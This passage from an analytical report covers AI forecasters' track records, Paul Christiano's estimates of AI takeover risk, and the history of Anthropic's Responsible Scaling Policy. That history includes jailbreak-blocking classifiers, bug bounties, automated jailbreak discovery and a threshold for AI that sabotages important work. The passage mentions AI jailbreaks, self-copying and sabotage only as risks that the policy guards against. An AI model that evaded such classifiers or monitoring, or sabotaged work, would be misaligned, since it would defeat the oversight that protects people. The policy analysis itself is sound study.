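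The main reply to the first charge is that most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI and careers, compared forecasts with about 18 months of events. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so someone who heard them say "six months" and assumed six to eighteen would have done well.

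| What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI completes 80% of software tasks that take a person three hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
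| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion a year |
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |

The AI researchers' median forecast, in the last row, was about 28 years too late. That error is almost as large as that of the 1958 chess forecast, which was 29 years too early. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, even though it was somewhat too fast overall.

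Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he was not a neutral judge. But he included his own mistakes, and most of the figures are easy to check. The bigger limitation is that he mostly scored forecasts about tests and revenue. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. His results are good evidence against the claim that predictions of rapid AI progress were false alarms. They don't show that the forecasters are right about catastrophe, which depends on whether people can control the systems they build.

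The skeptics have mixed records too. Marcus writes in *Breaking news AGI is not imminent* that he predicted there would be no AGI in 2025, and that he regretted Musk had not taken his million-dollar bet. That prediction was correct. But when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast in July 2025 the kind of progress in mathematics that AI has since made, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". He has also said that AGI will not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

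*My AI Predictions for 2027*, by another skeptic, predicts that by the end of that year AI will not be meaningfully improving itself, will not have fully automated AI research and will not outperform most AI researchers or coders. This directly contradicts the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which makes the two sides easier to compare. If companies do not slow down, at least one side will be wrong, though they could still dispute what counts as "meaningfully" improving.

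Mowshowitz answers instead that past failed predictions are unimportant and what matters is what happens next. This is true of the danger itself, which doesn't depend on anyone's record. But most people can't judge the technical evidence themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe, and a forecaster's record is one of the few things they can check.

### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano's Toronto lectures began the day before the AI Futures Project published its November update. His warning carried unusual weight because he had helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and had led safety work at a US government institute. In an earlier interview, Patel described Christiano's timelines as relatively modest, with a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano now put the chance at one in three for the next year alone without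 a slowdown, more than double his old figure for 2030.

Christiano put most of the takeover risk in the later part of his three-year period, but Wells reports that he also saw "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months". He gave a takeover in the first year only a 10% chance, so if November 2027 comes without one, trust in him should fall only from 50% to about 49%. Three years at full speed without a takeover would be a much stronger test, because he gave a takeover roughly even odds over that period, and should lower trust in him to about 34%.

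Wells summarized the lectures under the line "AI will probably kill most of us", but Christiano had said only that, for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. A cause of death can be more likely than any other and still be unlikely. Heart disease, the leading cause in the United States, accounts for only about a fifth of deaths. Readers of *AI 2027* made the same mistake when they treated its most likely year as a confident prediction.

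Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer for whom the lectures are named, supported Christiano's general message. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He did not endorse the three-year figure in the remarks Field quotes.

The warnings from Christiano and the AI Futures Project are also less independent than they appear. Constantin reports that Christiano attributed his change of view partly to METR's finding, which was also the largest influence on the AI Futures Project's update. He also cited hundreds of new mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. Their agreement should therefore count as somewhat more than one piece of evidence, but much less than two. If METR's estimate turns out too high, several well-known forecasters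 will have been wrong together, and the public may blame the whole field.

Christiano also wanted companies to stop improving their training methods until they could protect those methods from theft, which he thought would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people shared this view. If the warning proved false, companies that had paused for a year would probably be slow to forgive it.

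### Did the changed dates cost trust?

No poll or experiment seems to have measured whether the revisions to *AI 2027* changed how much people trust its authors, or AI forecasters in general. The clearest reaction from an official came from Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI. According to Marcus, Krishnan was angry at having been misled when Kokotajlo moved his date later in 2025. But Krishnan had come to government from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has opposed strict AI rules, so he may not have trusted the forecasters much to begin with. It is also not known whether he changed his mind when the dates moved earlier again.

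The closest experiment tested whether the date itself matters. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. According to ScienceBlog, some read forecasts that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. People who saw the earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. But according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would happen or whether the government should respond, for example by retraining workers.

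If an early date has little effect on people, forecasters gain little by naming one and may not lose much when they change it. That is only a guess, because Menon and Zhang asked about jobs rather than catastrophe and did not test how people react to a revision. The public may also not keep track of dates. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023 the median American adult expected AGI within two years. The survey did not define AGI, so when 2025 ended, some of those people may have thought it had already arrived.

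Researchers could now get better evidence by contacting Menon and Zhang's participants again. One group read a forecast for 2026, which is nearly over, and another read one for 2060. Giving both groups the same new warning could show whether the people whose date had passed were less willing to believe it.

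## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI company. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI. The policy is a good test of if-then commitments because one of Anthropic's models came close to a trigger and the company later withdrew its most demanding promise.

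### AI Safety Levels and the pause clause

Anthropic (2023) modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions from laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. Each ASL paired a set of capabilities with a set of safeguards.

| Level | What a model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | None |
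| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of danger, such as giving bioweapons information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves, and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and act without human help | Security that would probably stop thieves other than states, and no release until expert testers have tried and failed to get dangerous help |
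| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. It judged how much risk a model added by comparing it with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' AI models from the comparison, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

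Some safeguards applied to releasing a model and others to having one, since thieves could steal a dangerous model even if Anthropic never released it. The company could therefore have to stop training as well as delay a release. On the second page, in bold type, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build them before it could meet the safety requirements.

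The policy said what Anthropic would do if a model in training did well enough on a test to suggest it was nearing the next level. If the required security was ready, Anthropic would put it in place and continue training. If not, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, Anthropic would write a better test and resume. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

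The main gap was ASL-4, which the policy left undefined. Anthropic did not think it could sensibly define safeguards for systems nobody had built, so it promised to define each level before training models at the level below. It also reserved the right to change the policy with its board's approval. It expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a level. It could imagine substantially loosening the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

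### Revisions before the first trigger

Anthropic published version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024. A model that showed early signs of acting autonomously would now get more testing instead of automatically requiring ASL-3 safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that such limited abilities didn't justify them. Anthropic also stopped promising a sixfold safety margin because nobody knew how to measure it reliably. A new footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

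In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also lists ways it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They were small, and outsiders would probably not have learned of some of them otherwise, so the admissions are modest evidence that the company took its policy seriously.

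In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each safety level in advance, saying that dangerous capabilities did not naturally fall into levels. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who could get access to systems holding the weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get help by bypassing its restrictions. Later that month Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized the company for changing its commitments. "Quietly" is a little unfair, since Anthropic recorded both changes in the policy's changelog. But both made the policy easier to comply with shortly before Anthropic first used the ASL-3 safeguards.

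### The biological-weapons trigger

By 2025 Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. The company judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February, was far enough below this threshold not to need them. But the model showed improvement on related tests, so Anthropic decided to have the safeguards ready for its next model, which would be its most advanced.

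Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that when that model, Claude Opus 4, was ready in May, it did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 passed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. It therefore released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, which is how Karnofsky's buffer is supposed to work.

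Making a biological weapon takes many steps that often go wrong, so a novice would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic therefore designed its protections against misuse mainly to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past all of them, and worried less about single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. Its main defense was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers as they are produced and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trained them on AI-written examples of forbidden, acceptable and borderline conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The company paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and exempted some vetted customers with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous biology.

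Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Employees needed another person's approval each time they accessed the weights, and the permission expired automatically. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are so large, a low enough limit would make copying them take a long time, giving Anthropic a chance to notice a theft.

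Anthropic did not publish a total cost. Its tests suggested that the classifiers would add a "moderate" amount of computing to normal operations. The classifiers also sometimes blocked harmless requests. About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% it had expected to need. Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) called the costs "reasonable". Karnofsky, who had advised on the work, was unsure whether the protections against jailbreaks had been worth the effort, but he thought the company would not have built anything as strong without the policy.

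This is the best evidence that Anthropic's if-then commitments affected what it did. The company spent money and effort on a risk it was unsure about, when US law did not require it. However, it didn't have to pause, and it released its new model with the safeguards already working. In the earlier example, keeping a promise raised trust from 50% to 75%. If the promise is easy enough that 60% of unreliable companies would keep it, instead of 30%, trust should rise only to 60%.

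Because Anthropic called the safeguards a precaution, it was also unclear which of its other promises now applied. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Obsolete article asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its original promise to define ASL-4 in time, given that it had never said Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model. The policy no longer contained that promise by then, but the question shows how a company can act responsibly on one safeguard while leaving open whether a model has met the trigger for others.

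In February 2026 Anthropic was still unsure how much biological risk its models posed. They passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

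### What version 3.0 promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole document with version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has no general promise to pause. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low.

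| If AI can | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make such weapons with the potential for far more damage than Covid-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat | Make the same kind of argument about well-funded teams, which would probably require security against state-level thieves |
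| Sabotage important work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on what its models can and tend to do, how it monitors them, and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out such sabotage |

A fourth threshold covers AI that can automate or greatly speed up research. Anthropic's own plans are still if-then commitments, but it now promises only safeguards it already has or expects to be able to build. It says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own.

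An appendix to the policy describes how competitors' behavior would affect what Anthropic does. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that passes the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safety. If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to catch up, but will not necessarily delay development or release.

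The promises to delay therefore don't apply in a close race where even one leading competitor is careless, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. They are also hard to check because their triggers depend on what rival companies are building in private and how well they protect it, and Anthropic decides whether its evidence is clear enough. Its 2023 triggers were vague too, but Anthropic could at least test its own models.

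The policy instead relies more on disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must say how large the remaining risk is and why the benefits justify it. If it goes ahead with a high-risk system partly because competitors' systems are dangerous anyway, it must explain the comparison and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

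Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model past the research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers would see almost everything and could publish criticism of the company. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require such a review, though it was already running trial reviews.

### Anthropic's three reasons

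Anthropic's first reason for the rewrite was that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that when a model reached one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but it had little chance of convincing them if it was unsure whether its own model had passed the threshold. The company admitted that using thresholds to build more agreement about the risks "did not play out in practice", although it saw some effect.

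The second reason was that governments were prioritizing economic growth and competition, and safety had gained little ground in Washington. The third was that no single company could achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a study by the think tank RAND, which found that security able to stop top-priority attacks by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

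Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. Keeping the structure that way would have been worse than changing it, because outsiders could have mistaken weak safeguards for strong ones.

Some reasons for dropping the pause are weaker than others. Ambiguity makes it harder to persuade other people, but in 2025 Anthropic had handled it by taking precautions when it was unsure. The lack of adequate safeguards was the very situation the pause was meant for. Anthropic promised to pause in 2023 because, it wrote, higher levels might require research breakthroughs.

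Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful companies stopped while others continued, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This could be true, depending on how many customers and researchers would move to less careful companies and whether a pause would alarm governments enough to make them act. Anthropic gave no estimate of either. It also stands to gain a great deal from continuing, so outsiders have good reason to want stronger evidence than its own judgment.

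### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it did, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 1 April 2026. He thought people had relied on the old policy when deciding whether to support or work for Anthropic, and that the company had benefited from their trust. He credited the company for announcing the change openly instead of waiting until it wanted to release a model the old policy ruled out.

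Much of his evidence comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Campbell and colleagues call a promise of that kind "Odyssean". In an earlier LessWrong exchange, someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause clause and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy".

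Anthropic's official statements gave a similar impression. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its policy and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the commitment had always depended on what competitors did.

The main defense is that Anthropic always said the policy would change. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary". Hubinger said after the rewrite that he had claimed only that the policy's conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

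Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, gave a more candid defense, which Mowshowitz quotes. He thought the new policy was better and that no version had properly explained what a "commitment" meant. But he conceded that the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the promises sound much firmer than they turned out to be. He said this showed poor judgment, including his own. He and Habryka both thought Karnofsky had consistently described the promises as less binding.

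The right to revise is a weaker defense than it appears. Anthropic's rules allowed it to change the policy, and it followed the procedure for doing so. But Anthropic had said that most changes would be incremental, so a reader in 2023 would have expected adjustments to the tests and safeguards. Removing the pause was a much larger change, and the rogue-state emergency that might have justified a change that large had not happened. The footnote added in 2024 made the later promise conditional, but it applied when a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to pass one first.

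It seems fairest to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep that promise. There is no clear case in which the old policy required a pause and the company carried on anyway. But Anthropic had encouraged the public to rely on the promise, and the public never agreed to release the company from it.

Unlike the central banks' 2014 guidance, Anthropic's new policy permits something the old one ruled out. It should therefore lower trust at least as much as replacing the threshold did in the earlier example, where trust fell from 50% to 33%. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached its existing threshold for automated research. Anthropic's openness about the change counts in its favor, since a company that wanted to deceive people could have kept the pause clause and ignored it.

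Some critics thought Anthropic was right to drop the promise but should still face consequences for having made it. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it. He also thought pausing only because of the policy would look like self-sabotage. Mowshowitz agreed that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to keep a promise that no longer made sense just because it had made it. These critics complained that Anthropic's next promise would be less credible. In a follow-up, Mowshowitz wrote that the company now promises to make a good argument before releasing a model, and also decides what counts as one.

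There is some direct evidence of lost credibility. One reader commented under Mowshowitz's post that they no longer took any of Anthropic's statements at face value. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, recalled that employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and that he heard about the scaling policy after that assurance had failed. But these reactions come from a few people who follow AI safety closely, some of whom had distrusted Anthropic for years. Nobody seems to have surveyed a wider audience before and after the change.

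The same reader was upset that people were criticizing Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, which the reader thought took safety less seriously. This is a problem for if-then commitments, because critics can more easily fault a company that makes a clear promise than one that promises little. If critics attack only the broken promises, other companies will learn to make vaguer ones.

Williams and Freund started out critical of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause clause and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the clause and use the exception for competitors, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the clause, explain why and offer something in exchange. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause was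 likely.

The policy's starting point also changed. Anthropic originally began with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not follow. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The company did not remove any protection already in place, so the loosening affects only future models.

Their analysis supports being honest about the pause more than it supports making so few firm commitments. They point out that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve releases above a certain capability level. Either commitment would have been easy to make and to check. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports, and they argue that a company which blames collective action problems should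 campaign harder for regulation. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that without a threshold that can halt development, danger could rise slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company is free to do this, so the clarification adds no commitment. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

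### How Anthropic grades its dated goals

The other replacement for the pause is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, most with target dates. These are weak dated commitments. Anthropic says they are not binding, but it promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken the goals just because it is missing them. It hopes the prospect of public embarrassment will get different parts of the company to work together, as the ASL-3 requirements did.

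One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 concerned red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic was to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. To judge whether it had succeeded, Anthropic would write a report on whether its own findings were more substantial overall. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, according to its *Previous goals* (2026).

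Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, 12 weeks early. It had built an automated system and compared the system with bounties that ran between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 contests and tied in the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

This is much easier to assess than whether a model could "significantly help" someone make a weapon. Anthropic had described the test and set the date in advance, and the margin was wide. Comparing the system with the best human entry in each contest is also a demanding way to measure what the participants could do together. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the test and graded the result. The comparison it reported covered only biological weapons, although the goal also included chemical weapons. When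 Anthropic announced the result on 19 October, it had not yet published the details outsiders would need to check it.

The other goals that Anthropic has removed from the list had more mixed results.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided not to set a follow-up goal |
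| Analyze what extreme security would require | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without much work on physical security |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic announced on 8 July that it had met the goal |
| Check systematically that its training and models follow its published principles for Claude | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |

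Anthropic postponed the security analysis ten days before it was due, saying that other security work would do more good. It retired the last goal 18 days after the target date. By its own account, it had tested its arguments about Claude's behavior less extensively than intended, and had stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing new. The postponement and the retirement may both have been sensible, but a company would also make such changes if a goal had become inconvenient.

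Anthropic (2026) logs every change to the Roadmap and keeps the old wording online, so people can check whether the company does what it says. This makes the Roadmap a better record of the company's follow-through than a trigger that no model has definitely reached. However, Anthropic chose goals it thought it could achieve, and missing one does not oblige it to delay a model. The old pause clause was never clearly tested, but it would have required the company to stop.

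## Anthropic's research threshold, declared met in November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's research threshold while it was still "evaluating the implications". The threshold concerns AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and for now Anthropic applies it only to research on AI itself. If AI makes AI improve much faster, models could reach all of the policy's other thresholds in quick succession. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards without claiming that its model had reached the trigger for them.

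### Three wordings in five months

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024. It has rewritten the definition twice since version 3.0 of its policy came out in February 2026.

| Version | What meets the threshold | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February) | A model could fit two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 (2 April) | Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate, plausibly due in large part to automated research, and the trend could bring even more acceleration | The rate it would expect without much help from AI |
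| 3.4 (8 July) | The same, except that the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration | Both that rate and the fastest it has observed, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI |

Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, Anthropic changed its test from what one model could do to how fast models were improving and whether AI was a large part of the reason. It also added a second way to meet the threshold, which is having models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

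The July rewrite settled a question raised in discussion about which rate of progress to compare against. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to 70% of its best earlier rate, and AI brings it up to 140%. Anthropic would have met the threshold under the April wording, because AI had doubled the rate, but not under the July wording, because progress would be only 1.4 times the best earlier rate. Anthropic explained that in such a case the trend might just continue, whereas it wanted the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI faster and faster. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

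The July version is therefore harder to meet than the April one, and it took effect a week before 15 July, the assessment date for the models in Anthropic's next Risk Report. A change like that deserves suspicion, but Anthropic published its reason in the policy's changelog, and the reason makes sense. Four months later, the company declared the stricter threshold met, which would be unlikely if it had changed the threshold to avoid meeting it.

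Doubling the rate of progress is also harder than it sounds, because gains multiply from year to year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would have to match two normal years, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

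Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much more labor researchers would need to find improvements two to three times as fast with the same computing power. If labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, they would need four to nine times as much. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so she thinks the figure today may be about ten. Anthropic's staff had informally reported that the company's internal models made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures are rough, but a company that meets this threshold has probably already changed how it does most of its research.

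### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

METR (2026) had been checking Anthropic's reasoning since the spring. In May it found that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the survey's sample size and question framing made it weak evidence about the risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

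Anthropic published its 186-page second Risk Report on 14 August. A blog post on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. The company's position then changed quickly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering.

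| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Signs point to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
| 2 November | First amended prospectus | Anthropic has missed such an acceleration before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
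| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, describing the model's abilities and risks | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR could read a private version of the August report, which was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have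 been more informative to the public than "less than two".

The public statement was true, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR's reviewers also agreed, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. But in February Anthropic had given up its general promise to pause and offered more disclosure in exchange. A public report that sounds more certain than the private one weakens the disclosure that was supposed to make up for the lost promise.

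In the last two documents in the table, Anthropic wrote on 9 November that its newest released model had not met the threshold and on 10 November that the company had. Zinner points out that both can be true. The system card was about one model. For the prospectus, Anthropic considered its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this with the words "observe or expect". The new prospectus also left out an earlier sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

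There is good reason to let expectations count, because a company finishes the research behind a model before anyone can test the model. Faster research therefore shows up in test scores only after a delay, and if Anthropic waited for the scores, it would put safeguards in place too late. Counting expectations serves much the same purpose as Karnofsky's buffer.

However, it also means that a forecast can meet the condition in an if-then commitment. Anthropic did not explain in the prospectus which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. If progress slows in 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the declaration was a false alarm. That makes the declaration harder to check than the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which include dates and probabilities.

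### What METR measured and what Anthropic removed

On the same day as its review, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time researchers inside the company for the 11 weeks ending on 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on tests, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

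The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 this number had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less specialized for tests than its competitors'. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

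*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration in research. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

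Cotra, who had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's figures support her on one of the two comparisons in the July wording, since 1.9 is close to double the earlier rate. They support her less well on the other, because if 80% of the acceleration came from AI, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI raised that by a factor of about 1.6. This is a rough calculation from a guess and a yearly average, and the current pace could be higher. Careful people could therefore use the same public figures and disagree about whether Anthropic had met its threshold.

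The public figures are also a small part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI, as well as forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its declaration five days later. The public can therefore examine the index but can't check METR's explanation of the acceleration or the forecasts.

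Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help less careful companies do it. But that account would be just as useful to commercial rivals, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety. METR's terms offered some protection by letting it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

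### What the policy required next

For a company at this threshold, version 3.4 lists Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to:

- carry out ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything"
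- test systematically what its models tend to do and whether its own tests would catch a problem
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty, a goal it had declared complete in October
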